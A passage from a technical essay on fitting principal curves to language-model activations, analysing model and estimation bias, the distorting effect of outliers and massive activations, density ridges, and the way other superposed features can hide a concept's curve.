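A reasonable input to the algorithm is one activation per text, always from the same kind of position, such as the last token of a title. Mixing positions would add differences unrelated to the concept. Each layer needs its own run, because the network may bend or rotate the feature from one layer to the next, and a curve fitted to activations pooled across layers would average over different shapes.

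The next choice is how many dimensions to keep. Projecting the activations onto their leading principal components reduces the computation needed for the fit and removes some noise, but also any part of the curve that lies in the discarded dimensions. Rescaling the remaining dimensions is risky. Hastie advises standardizing variables measured in different units but not those that share the same units, and shows that stretching one coordinate of a spherical cloud can create as much linear structure as one likes. Scaling up weak components of the activations could create structure in the same way.

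Hastie got the most satisfactory results with kernel smoothers, which take a weighted average over all points, and with locally weighted straight-line fits. With a fixed span, the computation for both grows roughly with the square of the number of points. Unweighted local line fits are less smooth, but their computation grows only in proportion to the number of points, and Hastie recommends them for large samples. The algorithm runs the chosen smoother once per dimension in every iteration.

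Projection takes most of the running time on larger data sets, according to the princurve change log on R-universe. The exact method compares every point with every segment of a curve with as many corners as there are data points. For the 29,503 titles in Modell's data and activations with 3,584 entries, that would take about 3 trillion multiplications per iteration. Hastie's faster alternative uses a search tree to find the nearest corner and then checks only the two adjacent segments, but such trees lose much of their advantage in high dimensions. The package can instead approximate the curve by a fixed number of points, and Hastie and colleagues suggest about 100. Using 100 points and reducing the activations to 50 dimensions would cut the count to about 150 million, some 20,000 times fewer.

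## Model bias and estimation bias

If a network represents a concept's values along a curve and noise scatters the activations around it, the Hastie-Stuetzle algorithm distorts the curve in two ways. Model bias is the gap between the generating curve and the principal curve of the noisy distribution, and it remains even with unlimited data. It pushes bends outwards, away from their center of curvature. Estimation bias comes from averaging over a stretch of the curve instead of a single position, and it pulls bends inwards. Hastie derived both biases for a circle.

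### Noise around a circle

If points are spread evenly around a circle of radius r and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s is added to both coordinates, the resulting distribution does not change under rotation about the center. The average distance from the center is therefore the same for the points that project to each spot on the circle, and this distance is the radius of the self-consistent circle.

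To calculate it, take a point generated at (r, 0), which the noise moves to (r + e₁, e₂). Its distance from the center is

√((r + e₁)² + e₂²) ≈ r + e₁ + e₂²/(2r).

On average e₁ is zero and e₂² is s², so the radius of the principal curve is about

r + s²/(2r).

The noise towards or away from the center, e₁, averages out, but the noise along the tangent, e₂, does not, because a step along the tangent in either direction leads outside the circle. Hastie describes the same effect in terms of mass, since more of the points in the wedge that projects to a short arc lie outside the circle than inside.

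If s is a quarter of r, the radius grows to 1.031r. The data lie closer on average to this larger circle than to the one that generated them, so a better fit is not evidence of a more accurate curve. The average squared distance is smaller by about s⁴/(4r²), which is 1.6% of s² in this example.

More data does not help either. In *Principal Curves*, Kégl (1999) fitted closed chains of straight segments to noisy samples from a circle of radius 1. With s = 0.4, the formula gives a radius of 1.08. The fitted chains had an average radius of 1.084 with 1,000 points and 1.083 with 10,000.

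### Averaging over an arc

Now suppose there is no noise, but each average covers an arc of angle a. Centered on the horizontal axis, the arc runs from −a/2 to a/2, and a point at angle θ has horizontal coordinate r cos θ. The average of these coordinates is

r · sin(a/2)/(a/2),

and the vertical coordinates average to zero. The averaged point therefore lies inside the circle. With noise, the two effects multiply, and the fitted radius is about

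(r + s²/(2r)) · sin(a/2)/(a/2).

The table gives the fitted radius as a multiple of the true one. The span is the arc's share of the full circle.

| Span | No noise | Noise s = r/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.996 | 1.027 |
| 10% | 0.984 | 1.014 |
| 14% | 0.968 | 0.998 |
| 30% | 0.858 | 0.885 |
| 50% | 0.637 | 0.657 |

The two biases cancel at a span of about 14%. Hastie considers this small for moderate sample sizes, and Kégl notes that estimation bias tends to be much larger than model bias at spans suited to the amount of data. Fitting a straight line to the points in each arc, instead of averaging them, does not help on a circle, because the arc is symmetric about its middle and the line's value there equals the average.

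Both biases are largest where the curve bends most. *Monotone Curve Estimation via Convex Duality* describes the Hastie-Stuetzle method as biased around high-curvature areas, which applies to the principal curve itself as well as to the smoothing.

### Waves and helices

Model bias makes a circle larger and therefore less curved, but it makes a wave more sharply curved. Hastie added noise with s = 0.5 to a sine wave of amplitude 1 and wavelength 2π, whose smallest radius of curvature is 1. The averages of the points that projected to each position on the wave traced a taller wave, with a smallest radius of 0.88.

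The circle formula explains this. A crest with radius of curvature 1 should move outwards, and therefore up, by about s²/2 = 0.125. A trough moves down by the same amount, and the points halfway between, where the wave is straight, do not move. The wave keeps its length but its height grows to about 1.13, which makes its crests sharper. Hastie's simulated curve has a height of about 1/0.88, or 1.14.

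Hastie's curve comes from one averaging step starting at the true wave, and further steps would probably exaggerate the wave more. We can estimate by how much if we treat the wave as shallow. Noise along the wave reduces its height to 0.883 of the true value. As in the previous section, each exact step also adds (2πs/w)² times the current curve's height, where w is the wavelength. That factor is 0.25 here, so if we measure heights relative to the true wave, a step takes a curve of height h to 0.883 + 0.25h. Starting from 1, the height rises to 1.13 after one step and converges to 1.18.

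Smoothing can also change curvature in either direction. Hastie's example is a helix, a curve that winds around an axis as it climbs. Its coordinates are (cos t, sin t, bt), where b sets how quickly it climbs, and its radius of curvature is 1 + b². Averaging over a stretch multiplies the first two coordinates by some q below 1 but leaves the third unchanged, because averaging preserves straight lines. The new radius of curvature is (q² + b²)/q, and the change is

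(1 − q)(b² − q)/q.

This is positive when b² is greater than q. With q = 0.9, the radius of curvature of a steep helix with b = 2 rises from 5 to 5.34, so the helix becomes less bent. For a shallow helix with b = 0.5, it falls from 1.25 to 1.18, so the helix becomes more bent. Both helices get narrower and shorter.

The curvature of a curve fitted to activations is therefore hard to correct without knowing the shape of the underlying curve. A fitted curve that bends more sharply than expected might have been widened, like the sine wave, or narrowed, like the circle.

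### Why the cancellation is unreliable

It is tempting to choose the span at which the two biases cancel. For a gentle bend, this is easy to calculate. When a is small, sin(a/2)/(a/2) is close to 1 − a²/24. If the average covers a stretch of length L = ra, the inward shift is about L²/(24r), and the outward shift is s²/(2r). They are equal when

L = √12 · s ≈ 3.5s.

To this approximation, the length doesn't depend on the radius, so the same length works for tight and gentle bends. It also works for Hastie's sine wave, where a span of 27.6% of the wavelength would give L = 1.73. Hastie found that a 30% span roughly canceled the model bias and that a 40% span flattened the wave too much.

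This rule requires knowing s, however, and the relevant noise is the part along the curve, which caused the outward shift on the circle. The distances from the data to the fitted curve do not directly measure that part, because the line from a data point to its closest position on the curve is perpendicular to the curve. One could estimate s from these distances if the noise were equally large in all directions, but there is little reason to expect that of activations.

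The noise may also vary along the curve. Suppose s is r/4 on one half of a circle and r/2 on the other. A 14% span gives the right radius in the middle of the quieter half, but a radius roughly 10% too large in the middle of the noisier half.

Unevenly spaced data causes a similar problem because the span is a fraction of the data points, not a length. Where the points are four times as dense, the same span covers a quarter of the length, and the inward shift is a sixteenth as large. A set of titles with many more recent releases than old ones could therefore give a curve that is too far out at one end and too far in at the other, even if noise and curvature are constant. The approximation would fail at very tight bends.

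Even if the ideal span were known, it might contain too few points. With 100 points around a circle and s = r/4, a 14% span averages 14 of them. The random error of that average is about s/√14, or 0.27s, in each coordinate. This is about twice the model bias of s/8, or 0.125s, that the span is supposed to cancel. The two would be equal with about 460 points around the circle. The total random error also grows with the number of dimensions.

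### Noise in the other dimensions

Qwen2.5-7B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so we need to know whether noise in all of them makes model bias very large. Hastie's analysis covers a circle in the plane and a sphere in three dimensions, but we can extend the circle result to any number of dimensions with a short calculation.

Split each data point into x, its two coordinates in the plane of the circle, and z, all its other coordinates. Let c be any point on the circle. The squared distance from the data point to c is

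‖x − c‖² + ‖z‖².

The second term is the same for every c, so the closest point on the circle depends only on x. If the noise is independent and equally large in every dimension, z has mean zero and is independent of x. The data points that project to the same point on the circle therefore have an average z of zero, and their average x is the same as in the two-dimensional case. The principal circle therefore stays in the plane and has radius r + s²/(2r), whether there are two dimensions or 3,584.

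With s = r/4 in each of 3,584 dimensions, a typical data point is about 15r from the circle, yet the self-consistent circle is only 3% too large. By the same argument, if a curve lies in a flat subspace, independent noise in the remaining dimensions adds no model bias. The curve for character counts nearly meets this condition, with a subspace of six dimensions.

This result depends on z averaging to zero at every position. That can fail if the rest of the activation varies with the concept. Even when it holds, the averages in a finite sample will not be exactly zero.

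### Effects on order, shape and length

On a circle, both biases move each average along its own radius. They change the circle's size, but the curve stays closed and the points keep their order around it. On other curves, they should also preserve the order as long as neighboring strands stay well apart. Model bias therefore mainly harms the recovery of shape and length.

Estimation bias harms these too, and a wide enough span can hide that a curve exists. Averaging a gentle ripple of wavelength w over a stretch of length L multiplies its height by sin(πL/w)/(πL/w). At L = w/2 the ripple keeps 64% of its height, and at L = w it disappears. Averaging over a full circle likewise shrinks a loop to its center. A wide span could erase the ripples in the character-count curve.

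The error in length depends on the radius of the bend. The outward shift lengthens a bend of radius r by a fraction s²/(2r²), and averaging over a stretch of length L shortens it by a fraction of about L²/(24r²). Suppose two decades take up equal lengths of the generating curve, one on a bend of radius 4s and the other on a bend of radius 8s. With L = 8s, the circle formula makes the first decade about 13% too short and the second about 3% too short.

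Estimation bias also affects the ends of an open curve, where the data lie mostly on one side, so a simple average falls short of the end. Local straight-line fits reduce this bias, though they make no difference in the middle of a circular arc.

### Smoothing the residuals

Banfield and Raftery (1989), in *Ice Floe Identification in Satellite Images Using Mathematical Morphology*, used closed principal curves to trace the outlines of ice floes. They wanted wide spans, which give smooth outlines, without the shrinkage. Their solution was to smooth the residuals instead of the data. A residual is the vector from a point's closest position on the current curve to the point itself. In each iteration, they average the residuals of points that project nearby, then move the curve by that average:

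new curve = current curve + average residual.

If all the data lie exactly on the current curve, averaging their coordinates would still pull a bend inwards, but averaging their residuals leaves the curve unchanged because the residuals are all zero.

The effect on a noisy circle is easy to calculate. Let the current circle have radius ρ, and let r* be the radius of the principal circle, about r + s²/(2r). The residuals point directly towards or away from the center and have average length r* − ρ. Averaging over an arc of angle a moves the circle by

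(r* − ρ) · sin(a/2)/(a/2).

As long as the arc is shorter than the full circle, the curve stops moving only when ρ = r*. With a 30% span, each pass closes 86% of the gap. The correction removes the estimation bias but leaves all of the model bias. At s = r/4 and a span of 14%, the original algorithm happens to return almost exactly the right radius, while the corrected algorithm returns 1.031r.

Banfield and Raftery report that their algorithm does not have the bias of the original, and they compare the two at spans of 20%, 30% and 50%. Their test could only have detected estimation bias, because they generated points on a circle and moved them only along the perpendicular, which produces no model bias. Kégl compared the algorithms on 100 points from a circle of radius 1, with noise in both coordinates (s = 0.2). The original algorithm was more biased than the corrected one, as expected.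 The model bias in that setting is only 2%, which would be hard to see in a plot.

The correction makes the choice of span less important and the number of passes more important. Each pass adds back some of what the earlier passes smoothed away, which can include noise. Hastie and colleagues note that Banfield suggested the bias correction that princurve applies to closed curves. A user fitting an open curve, such as one for the years of a century, would have to add a correction separately.

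### Changing the definition

Tibshirani (1992), in *Principal curves revisited*, addressed model bias by changing what counts as a principal curve. The new definition treats each data point as the result of two random steps. The first step draws a position Y along the curve, and the second draws the data point X from a distribution whose mean is f(Y). Kégl sets out the three conditions that the curve must satisfy:

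- The two steps together reproduce the distribution of X.
- The coordinates of X are independent of each other once Y is fixed.
- f(y) = E[X | Y = y] for every position y.

The last condition resembles self-consistency, but it averages the points generated from a position instead of the points that project to it. On the noisy circle, the points generated from (r, 0) average to (r, 0), because e₁ and e₂ have mean zero. The generating circle therefore satisfies the definition exactly. The same holds for any curve with independent, mean-zero noise added to its coordinates.

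In real data Y is unknown, so Tibshirani estimates the curve with the EM algorithm, a standard method for models with unobserved variables. Given the current curve and noise level, the algorithm calculates the probability that each data point came from each position on the curve. It then updates the curve and the noise level, weighting each point's contribution to each position by that probability. The Hastie-Stuetzle algorithm instead assigns each point entirely to its closest position.

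Kégl describes tests on several simulated and real data sets in which Tibshirani's estimation procedure did not produce better results than the Hastie-Stuetzle algorithm. *Representing complex data using localized principal components with application to astronomical data* (2007) credits Tibshirani's definition with fixing the mismatch between the generating curve and the principal curve, but notes that the algorithm still starts from the first principal component and bends it. It can therefore start with the points in the wrong order, as the Hastie-Stuetzle algorithm can, which may partly explain the results.

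The definition also allows several curves for the same distribution. For the evenly filled rectangle in the section on definitions, both the horizontal and the vertical midline satisfy all three conditions. In a finite sample, if a curve passes exactly through a data point, the likelihood can grow without bound as the noise level there shrinks towards zero. Preventing this requires a minimum noise level or some other restriction, and the fitted curve could depend on that choice.

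For activations, the independence condition is probably the biggest obstacle. If another concept adds a vector with many nonzero entries to some activations but not others, the corresponding coordinates vary together even when Y is fixed, and the generating curve is no longer guaranteed to satisfy the definition. Rotating the activations could remove the dependence for one such vector, but probably not for the large number of concepts that researchers suspect are in superposition.

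*Another look at principal curves and surfaces* does not consider model bias a defect. It argues that there is no great need to recover the generating curve, and treats the model of a curve plus noise as just a convenient way to produce test data. It proposes a different kind of principal curve, based on averages over flat slices of constant thickness instead of wedges. For data spread uniformly over a ring between radii R − d and R + d, this gives a circle of radius R, while the Hastie-Stuetzle circle has radius R + d²/(3R). According to the paper, neither has a clear advantage.

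That view is reasonable if the curve only summarizes the data, but it is less satisfactory for feature manifolds, where the aim is to find the points the network uses to represent the values of a concept. If the noise averages to zero for each value, those points are the centroids, and they lie on the generating curve. A researcher with labels can calculate the centroids directly, without projecting onto a curve, and so avoid model bias.

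## Outliers and noise in many dimensions

Principal curves and centroids both depend on averages. An average of 50 activations can be wrong because one of them is extreme or because all of them are noisy. Both problems are worse in language models, because a few activations are hundreds or thousands of times longer than the rest, and small errors in thousands of dimensions add up to a large total error.

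### One bad point

If one of the k points in a local average moves by a distance M, the average moves by M/k, so a single outlier can shift it arbitrarily far. In a running average, the same point belongs to k successive windows, so it displaces a whole stretch of the curve. At the end of an open curve, a local straight-line fit gives the last point a weight of about 4/k, so an outlier there moves the fitted endpoint about four times as far.

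The next projection uses the displaced curve. Points that used to project to the middle of the displaced stretch may now be closer to its ends or to another part of the curve. The next averages therefore combine different points, and the error in the curve's shape can put points in the wrong order along it.

Outliers can also make the first principal component a poor starting line for the curve. Suppose 1,000 activations have an average squared distance of 1 from their mean, and one of them is moved to a distance of 100. This adds about 100²/1,000 = 10 to the total variance, so that one point accounts for about 91% of it. The first principal component then points almost directly at the outlier, and the order of the other points along that line may be unrelated to the concept.

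Hastie created a false linear structure by stretching one coordinate. The same kind of structure can appear in activations even if the researcher rescales nothing, because the network produces some coordinates far larger than the others.

### Noise makes the curve too long

Noise can distort a curve badly even without outliers, as a hypothetical calculation illustrates. Suppose a network represents a concept on a circle of radius 1, and 1,000 data points come from evenly spaced positions on it. Every coordinate, inside and outside the circle's plane, has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s = 0.05. We know the correct order of the points, so we split them into 20 consecutive groups of k = 50, average each group, and join the means into a closed polygon.

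Without noise, neighboring means would be 0.312 apart. With noise, each coordinate of a mean has variance s²/50, and the difference between two independent means has twice that, or 0.0001. Adding up D coordinates gives

expected squared step = 0.312² + 2Ds²/k ≈ 0.0971 + 0.0001 · D.

In 64 dimensions, the typical step is 0.322 and the polygon is about 1.03 times as long as it would be without noise. In 4,096 dimensions, the size of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B, the typical step is 0.712 and the polygon is about 2.3 times as long. Random noise in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the true step, so it almost always lengthens that step, and the errors add up along the polygon instead of canceling.

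Noise distorts the polygon's shape before its length. Without noise, the polygon would turn by 18 degrees at each corner. Noise in a mean pushes the incoming and outgoing steps in opposite directions, so the typical turn is about 31 degrees in 64 dimensions and 103 degrees in 4,096. A plot of the polygon in the circle's plane would show almost none of this, because the noise there is only 0.007 per coordinate.

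Noise lengthens the curve less when the averages use separate groups of points than when they overlap. A running average over 50 points gives a curve with 1,000 corners, and each step between corners replaces only one point in the window. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise in each step is about 0.09 long, while the true step is 0.006, so the curve is about 14 times too long. A Gaussian-weighted average with the same noise at each position gives a smoother curve, but one that is still about 3.7 times too long.

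Adding data reduces the excess length slowly. If we keep 20 groups, we would need about 20,000 points to bring it down to 10%. We can correct the length without more data by splitting each group in half at random and calculating every step twice, once from each half. The noise in the two versions is independent, so their inner product equals the squared length of the true step on average. The curve itself remains as jagged as before.

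All of this assumes that we know the order. If we don't, the projection step has another problem, because each point pulls its own group's mean towards itself. In 4,096 dimensions, this reduces the point's squared distance to that mean by 2Ds²/k = 0.41 relative to its squared distances to the other means, while the true squared distance between neighboring means is 0.097. A point that starts in the group next to its correct one would therefore almost always stay there. In 64 dimensions, the reduction is 0.006, and the point could move. In high dimensions, the algorithm may therefore stop before it has found the right order.

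If the noise variance differs across dimensions, the total noise variance replaces Ds² in these formulas. The length calculation still holds as long as the noise in different activations is independent. Activations also vary because of the other concepts they represent, and that variation may not average out in the same way.

### Massive activations

In many language models, the activations of a few tokens contain a handful of enormous entries, called massive activations. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 open models, counting an entry as massive if it exceeded 100 in absolute value and was more than 1,000 times the median entry for the same token. Twenty had such entries. The largest was 13,248 in Qwen2.5-7B, against a median of 5, and almost 700,000 in Gemma3-27B-it.

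Small models can also have massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports values of about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. But not every model has them. Three of the four Qwen3.5 models that Chen and colleagues tested failed the criterion, and the largest value in those three was 956. Each model is therefore worth checking before fitting a curve.

In most of the models studied in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), one or two early blocks write these values into a few fixed coordinates, later layers carry them along, and blocks near the end cancel them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the values appear around the fourth or fifth of 28 layers and last almost to the end.

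The first token triggers massive activations most reliably. Sun and colleagues tested vocabulary items one at a time in the first position, and 98.4% of them produced massive activations in Qwen2.5-7B. Periods and newlines can also produce them later in a text. In a data set with bare song titles, a one-token title could therefore be an extreme outlier just because nothing comes before it. Putting the same few words before every title avoids this problem.

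Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* that the first token's activation can be 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual length in the middle layers. If one of 50 points were 1,000 times as far out as the others, it would move the average of all 50 by 20 times the typical distance.

They also proved that a single direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length of a set of activations, where M is the squared length of the first token's activation and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. If 99 activations have length 1 and the first has length 1,000, that share is at least 99.99%, whatever the other 99 represent. When they removed the contribution that creates the massive activation in LLaMA3 8B, the first token's activation stayed at most twice as long as those of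 the other tokens, and the dominance of one direction largely disappeared.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect on principal components. In the middle layers of ten models, the first component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. They recalculated its share without the first position, and without special tokens such as the start-of-text marker. The table gives results for texts of up to 128 tokens.

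| Model | All positions | Without the first | Without the first or special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Dropping the first position solves the problem in GPT-2 and Llama but hardly changes anything in Pythia or Qwen. The Llama result also depends on the automatic opening marker. When Delisle and Tan turned it off, the first component still held 91% of the variance after they dropped the first position.

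### What cleaning removes

The least drastic fix is to take every activation from the last token of a title, which excludes most of the problematic tokens. But the curve then describes the concept only at the chosen positions. For instance, a researcher who excludes newlines could miss what the network represents at those tokens.

A more general filter discards activations much longer than the median. Delisle and Tan tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base. At layer 7, a cutoff of 5, 10 or 20 times the median removed the same 0.8% of activations and reduced the first component's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. At layer 30, cutoffs of 5 and 10 also worked, but a cutoff of 20 removed nothing and left the share at 75%. The cutoff therefore needs checking at each layer. Checking which inputs the filter discards is also useful, since they may come disproportionately from one end of the concept's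 range.

A third option is to keep all the activations but subtract their projection onto the first principal component. This suits data in which outliers determine that component. In clean data, the component may be part of the feature. If the feature is a circle and the component lies in its plane, subtracting the projection flattens the circle into a line segment, making points on opposite sides coincide.

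The direction also affects the network's predictions. When Delisle and Tan deleted it inside Qwen-2.5-7B, the model's average prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. Subtracting it from a copy of the activations does not affect the model, but a curve fitted to the rest omits something the model uses.

Dividing each activation by its length limits how far out any point can be. This is well motivated, since each block in the models that Sun and colleagues studied applies a similar normalization to its input. But the division can change a feature's shape. Points of the form (1, t) lie on a straight line, and dividing them by their lengths moves them onto an arc. A line that passes through the origin collapses to two opposite points. A bend in normalized activations is therefore not evidence of a bend in the original ones.

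Rescaling every coordinate or principal component to the same variance is riskier, and Hastie warns that it could destroy some of the structure. Whitening, for example, gives every principal component a variance of 1. In the circle example, each direction in the circle's plane has a variance of about 0.5, and every other direction has only the noise variance of 0.0025. Whitening therefore expands the circle to a radius of 1.41 but raises the standard deviation of the noise in each direction outside its plane from 0.05 to 1. In 4,096 dimensions, the polygon through the 20 means would then be about 29 times too long, even if we knew the variances exactly.

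Reducing the number of dimensions removes most of the excess length, provided that the feature survives. In the circle example, the leading components would span the right plane because the circle's variance there is 200 times the noise variance, but real features may not stand out as much.

*Fresh in memory* (2025), for example, studied a model fine-tuned on two data sets in turn. A linear probe could tell the activations for the two sets apart, but they overlapped completely in a plot of the first two principal components because the signal lay in directions with low variance. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found a similar mismatch in GPT-2, where 2 of 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after block 3. Keeping only the high-variance directions destroyed the model's ability to predict text.

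### Weighting and other measures of distance

Hastie also tried a robust version of the algorithm. After the first iteration, each point gets a weight inversely proportional to its distance from the curve. The next smoothing step uses these weights and ignores any point whose weight is below a threshold.

Suppose that in a window of k points, the ordinary points lie at distance d from the curve and an outlier lies at distance M. The outlier's weight is proportional to 1/M, which cancels its extra distance. It therefore moves the average by only about d/k, no more than an ordinary point does, however large M is.

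Hastie applied the method to 64 geological core samples, using measurements of three minerals. The procedure set aside four outliers, and the curve explained 82% of the variance, compared with 55% for the principal component line. The order of the samples along the curve mostly matched the order of their depths in the ground, which the fit had not used.

The match failed where the curve fitted badly, which is also where the four outliers were. Hastie therefore called them "model outliers", since the measurements may have been fine and the curve wrong. A distant group of activations could likewise be noise or a second branch of the feature. The weights also cannot protect the starting line, because they take effect only after the first iteration.

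High dimensions weaken the method further. In the 4,096-dimensional circle example, ordinary points lie about 3.2 from the circle, and their distances vary by only about 0.035. Moving a point by another 1, the circle's radius, in a random direction increases its distance to about 3.35, so its weight falls by only 5%. Inverse-distance weights can therefore limit the influence of a massive activation but would do little about a point displaced by only the circle's radius. A sharp threshold could catch such a point if the noise were really this uniform.

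Another approach is to replace squared distance with a different loss function. *Estimation via length-constrained generalized empirical principal curves under small noise* allows functions such as x/(1 + x), where x is a point's distance from the curve. A point at distance 1 then contributes 0.5 and a point at distance 1,000 contributes 0.999, so bending the curve towards the distant point barely reduces the total loss.

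The paper proves that a procedure based on such costs recovers the path of the true curve as the amount of data grows, without needing the noise level or the curve's length as input. With the cost x/(1 + x), outliers can be arbitrarily far away as long as their share of the data shrinks to zero. But the ordinary noise must also shrink to zero, and collecting more text does not make individual activations less noisy. The theorem guarantees only that the selected length will not be too short, not that it will be right. With actual data, the user would also have to choose the units of distance, because x/(1 + x) puts the boundary between near and far at 1.

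### Density ridges

*Locally Defined Principal Curves and Surfaces* (Ozertem and Erdogmus, 2011) replaces the mean with a local maximum of the data's density. Its principal curve is a ridge of that density. The density falls to either side of the ridge, but may rise or fall along it.

The precise definition of a ridge uses the gradient of the density, which points uphill, and the matrix of the density's second derivatives, whose eigenvectors are the directions of greatest and least curvature. In D dimensions, a point is on the ridge if the gradient is perpendicular to D − 1 of these eigenvectors and the density curves downwards along each of those D − 1. The remaining eigenvector gives the direction of the ridge.

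Outliers matter much less under this definition. A common density estimate adds up Gaussian bumps of width h (the bandwidth), one centered on each data point. At a distance of 5h, a bump has fallen to about four millionths of its peak height. Moving an outlier further away therefore reduces its effect on the main ridge, whereas it would increase its effect on a mean. The definition also needs no separate smoothness penalty and allows curves that are only smooth in pieces.

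Ridges have a bias of their own. For the noisy circle of radius r, the ridge of the estimated density has a radius of about

r − (s² + h²)/(2r).

The noise term points inwards and is as large as the outward model bias of a principal curve. The h² term comes from the kernel bumps used to smooth the density. *Log-concave Ridge Estimation* (2020) explains that the usual algorithm finds the ridge of the smoothed density, so any bias in the density estimate carries over to the ridge.

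The main obstacle is estimating a density in many dimensions. *Nonparametric ridge estimation* (2012) proves that, apart from a bias due to noise, the error shrinks at the rate

(log n / n)^(2/(D + 8)).

If we ignore the logarithm, halving this error takes 32 times as much data in 2 dimensions and about 540 million times as much in 50. The paper also gives a much faster rate for a fixed bandwidth, √(log n / n). Four times as much data then roughly halves the random error in any number of dimensions. The constants may still be worse in high dimensions, and the bias from smoothing remains.

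In the circle example with 4,096 dimensions, two data points from the same position on the circle are about 4.5 apart, because their noise differs in every coordinate. The bandwidth has to stay below about 0.7, or smoothing will fill in the circle and remove the ridge. Even at 0.7, one point's bump is less than a billionth as high at the other point as that point's own bump. Each data point is therefore an isolated peak, and a ridge search that starts from a data point would stop there. Starting close to the circle could work, but that requires already knowing roughly where the circle is.

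Ozertem and Erdogmus acknowledge the curse of dimensionality. They rely on the density estimate to handle outliers and smoothness, and note that the best density estimate does not necessarily give the best ridge estimate. A ridge search also returns unordered points, which a researcher would still have to link into a curve.

*Stable Density Ridges* (Qiao, 2026) proves that the standard search algorithm converges to the "stable ridge", which differs slightly from the classical ridge, so the algorithm's target had been misunderstood for years. Qiao also shows that the original algorithm is slow because its step size depends on the bandwidth, and proposes a more efficient version. A faster search would still need a good density estimate, so for activations it is practical to reduce the number of dimensions first, although this risks discarding the feature.

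## Other features in the same activations

The calculations so far have treated everything in an activation apart from the curve as random noise. Much of it is probably other information about the same input. For the title "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", an activation might represent the release date, but also that the work is a song, who recorded it and what language it is in. Modell writes such an activation as

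x = φ(z) + η(ξ).

Here z is the value of the concept under study, and φ(z) is the corresponding point on its curve. The variable ξ stands for everything else about the input, and η(ξ) is the vector it contributes. This is superposition with a curve in place of one of the directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) use a similar model as a working assumption, in which each activation is a sum of points from a few curves or surfaces out of a large collection.

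The model determines the curve only up to a shift, because adding a constant vector to φ and subtracting it from η leaves x unchanged. A shift doesn't affect the curve's shape or length. The model also rules out interactions. If a network represented the dates of famous songs more strongly than those of obscure ones, the curve would be larger for famous songs, so no single φ would fit both.

Independent noise outside the plane of a circle caused no model bias because it averaged to zero at every position. For the same reason, the whole cloud can have principal curves that follow other concepts instead of z. Suppose φ(z) and η(ξ) are independent, have mean zero and lie in perpendicular subspaces. Then any principal curve of η(ξ) alone is also a principal curve of x, because the closest point on it depends only on η(ξ), and φ(z) averages to zero among the points that project there. The definition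 of a principal curve therefore doesn't single out the curve for z. Since the algorithm usually starts from the direction with the most variance, it tends to follow whichever concept varies most in the data.

### An invisible circle

A constructed example, which does not come from the literature, shows how completely the algorithm can miss a curve. Let

x = (cos z, sin z, ξ),

where z is uniform around the circle, and ξ is independent of z with mean zero and variance v. The concept lies on a perfect circle of radius 1, with no noise in its plane.

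The straight line along the third axis is exactly self-consistent. The data points that project to height λ on this line are those with ξ = λ. They are spread evenly around a circle, so their average is (0, 0, λ), the point they project to.

The variance is 1/2 in each of the first two coordinates and v in the third. When v is greater than 1/2, the line along ξ is the first principal component, and the algorithm starts there. With unlimited data, one averaging step returns the same line, so the algorithm stops. A point's position along this line gives no information about z.

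The circle is also self-consistent, apart from the technical modification that closed loops need, because the points that project to any spot on it differ only in ξ, which averages to zero. The average squared distance is 1 for the line and v for the circle, so the circle fits better when v is below 1. At v = 0.75, the circle explains 57% of the variance and the line 43%, but the algorithm still returns the line. When v is below 1/2, the starting line is a diameter of the circle, and only the irregularities of a finite sample make the algorithm start bending it, as in Hastie's circle example.

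Those irregularities help less when the algorithm starts along ξ. As shown earlier, ripples around a long straight line grow if they are shorter than 2πσ, which is about 4.4 here because σ² = 1/2. The curve could then coil around the line and get closer to the data, but the order of points along it would still mostly follow ξ. A wide span would flatten the coil back into the line.

In this example, a plot of the second and third principal components would show the circle, but only because there is just one other feature and its variance is different. If v were 1/2, every direction would have the same variance, and the components could mix ξ with the circle in any way. Activations contain many features whose directions are not all perpendicular, so it is safer to isolate the right subspace before fitting a curve.

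### Selecting prompts

The simplest way to isolate a curve is to choose inputs for which ξ hardly varies. In the example, holding ξ fixed leaves only a circle. Bhalla and colleagues did something similar. They inserted different values of a concept into a fixed sentence, such as one giving the outside temperature, and recorded the last token's activation at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They used 150 temperatures, 99 ages and 199 years. The activations formed smooth curves in the leading principal components. When they moved an activation step by step between the average activations for neighboring values, the probabilities of related words also changed smoothly.

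With prompts like these, the first principal component is much more likely to be a useful line to start from, but two or three components may not be enough to contain the curve. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that for prompts containing temporal terms, it took 14 components to explain 90% of the variance at layer 7 of GPT-2. Some of those components may reflect variation in ξ that the prompts did not remove.

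Keeping the sentence fixed does not remove every other feature, because some change with z. Changing 72 degrees to 73, for example, also changes the last digit. Bhalla and colleagues found some sparse autoencoder directions that respond to the last digit of a year, and so become active every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. A curve fitted to these activations could therefore ripple every ten years because of how people write years rather than how the network represents time. The curve may also look different in other sentences, and selecting inputs can create a curve that is absent from the full data.

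### Grouping sparse autoencoder directions

A sparse autoencoder splits activations into directions without using labels. Using these directions to separate one concept from the rest is difficult because we have to find which of them belong to the same curve.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can cover a curve:

- In capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the curve's subspace and reconstructs every point on it.
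- In shattering, each direction covers a separate stretch of the curve.
- In dilution, many directions cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

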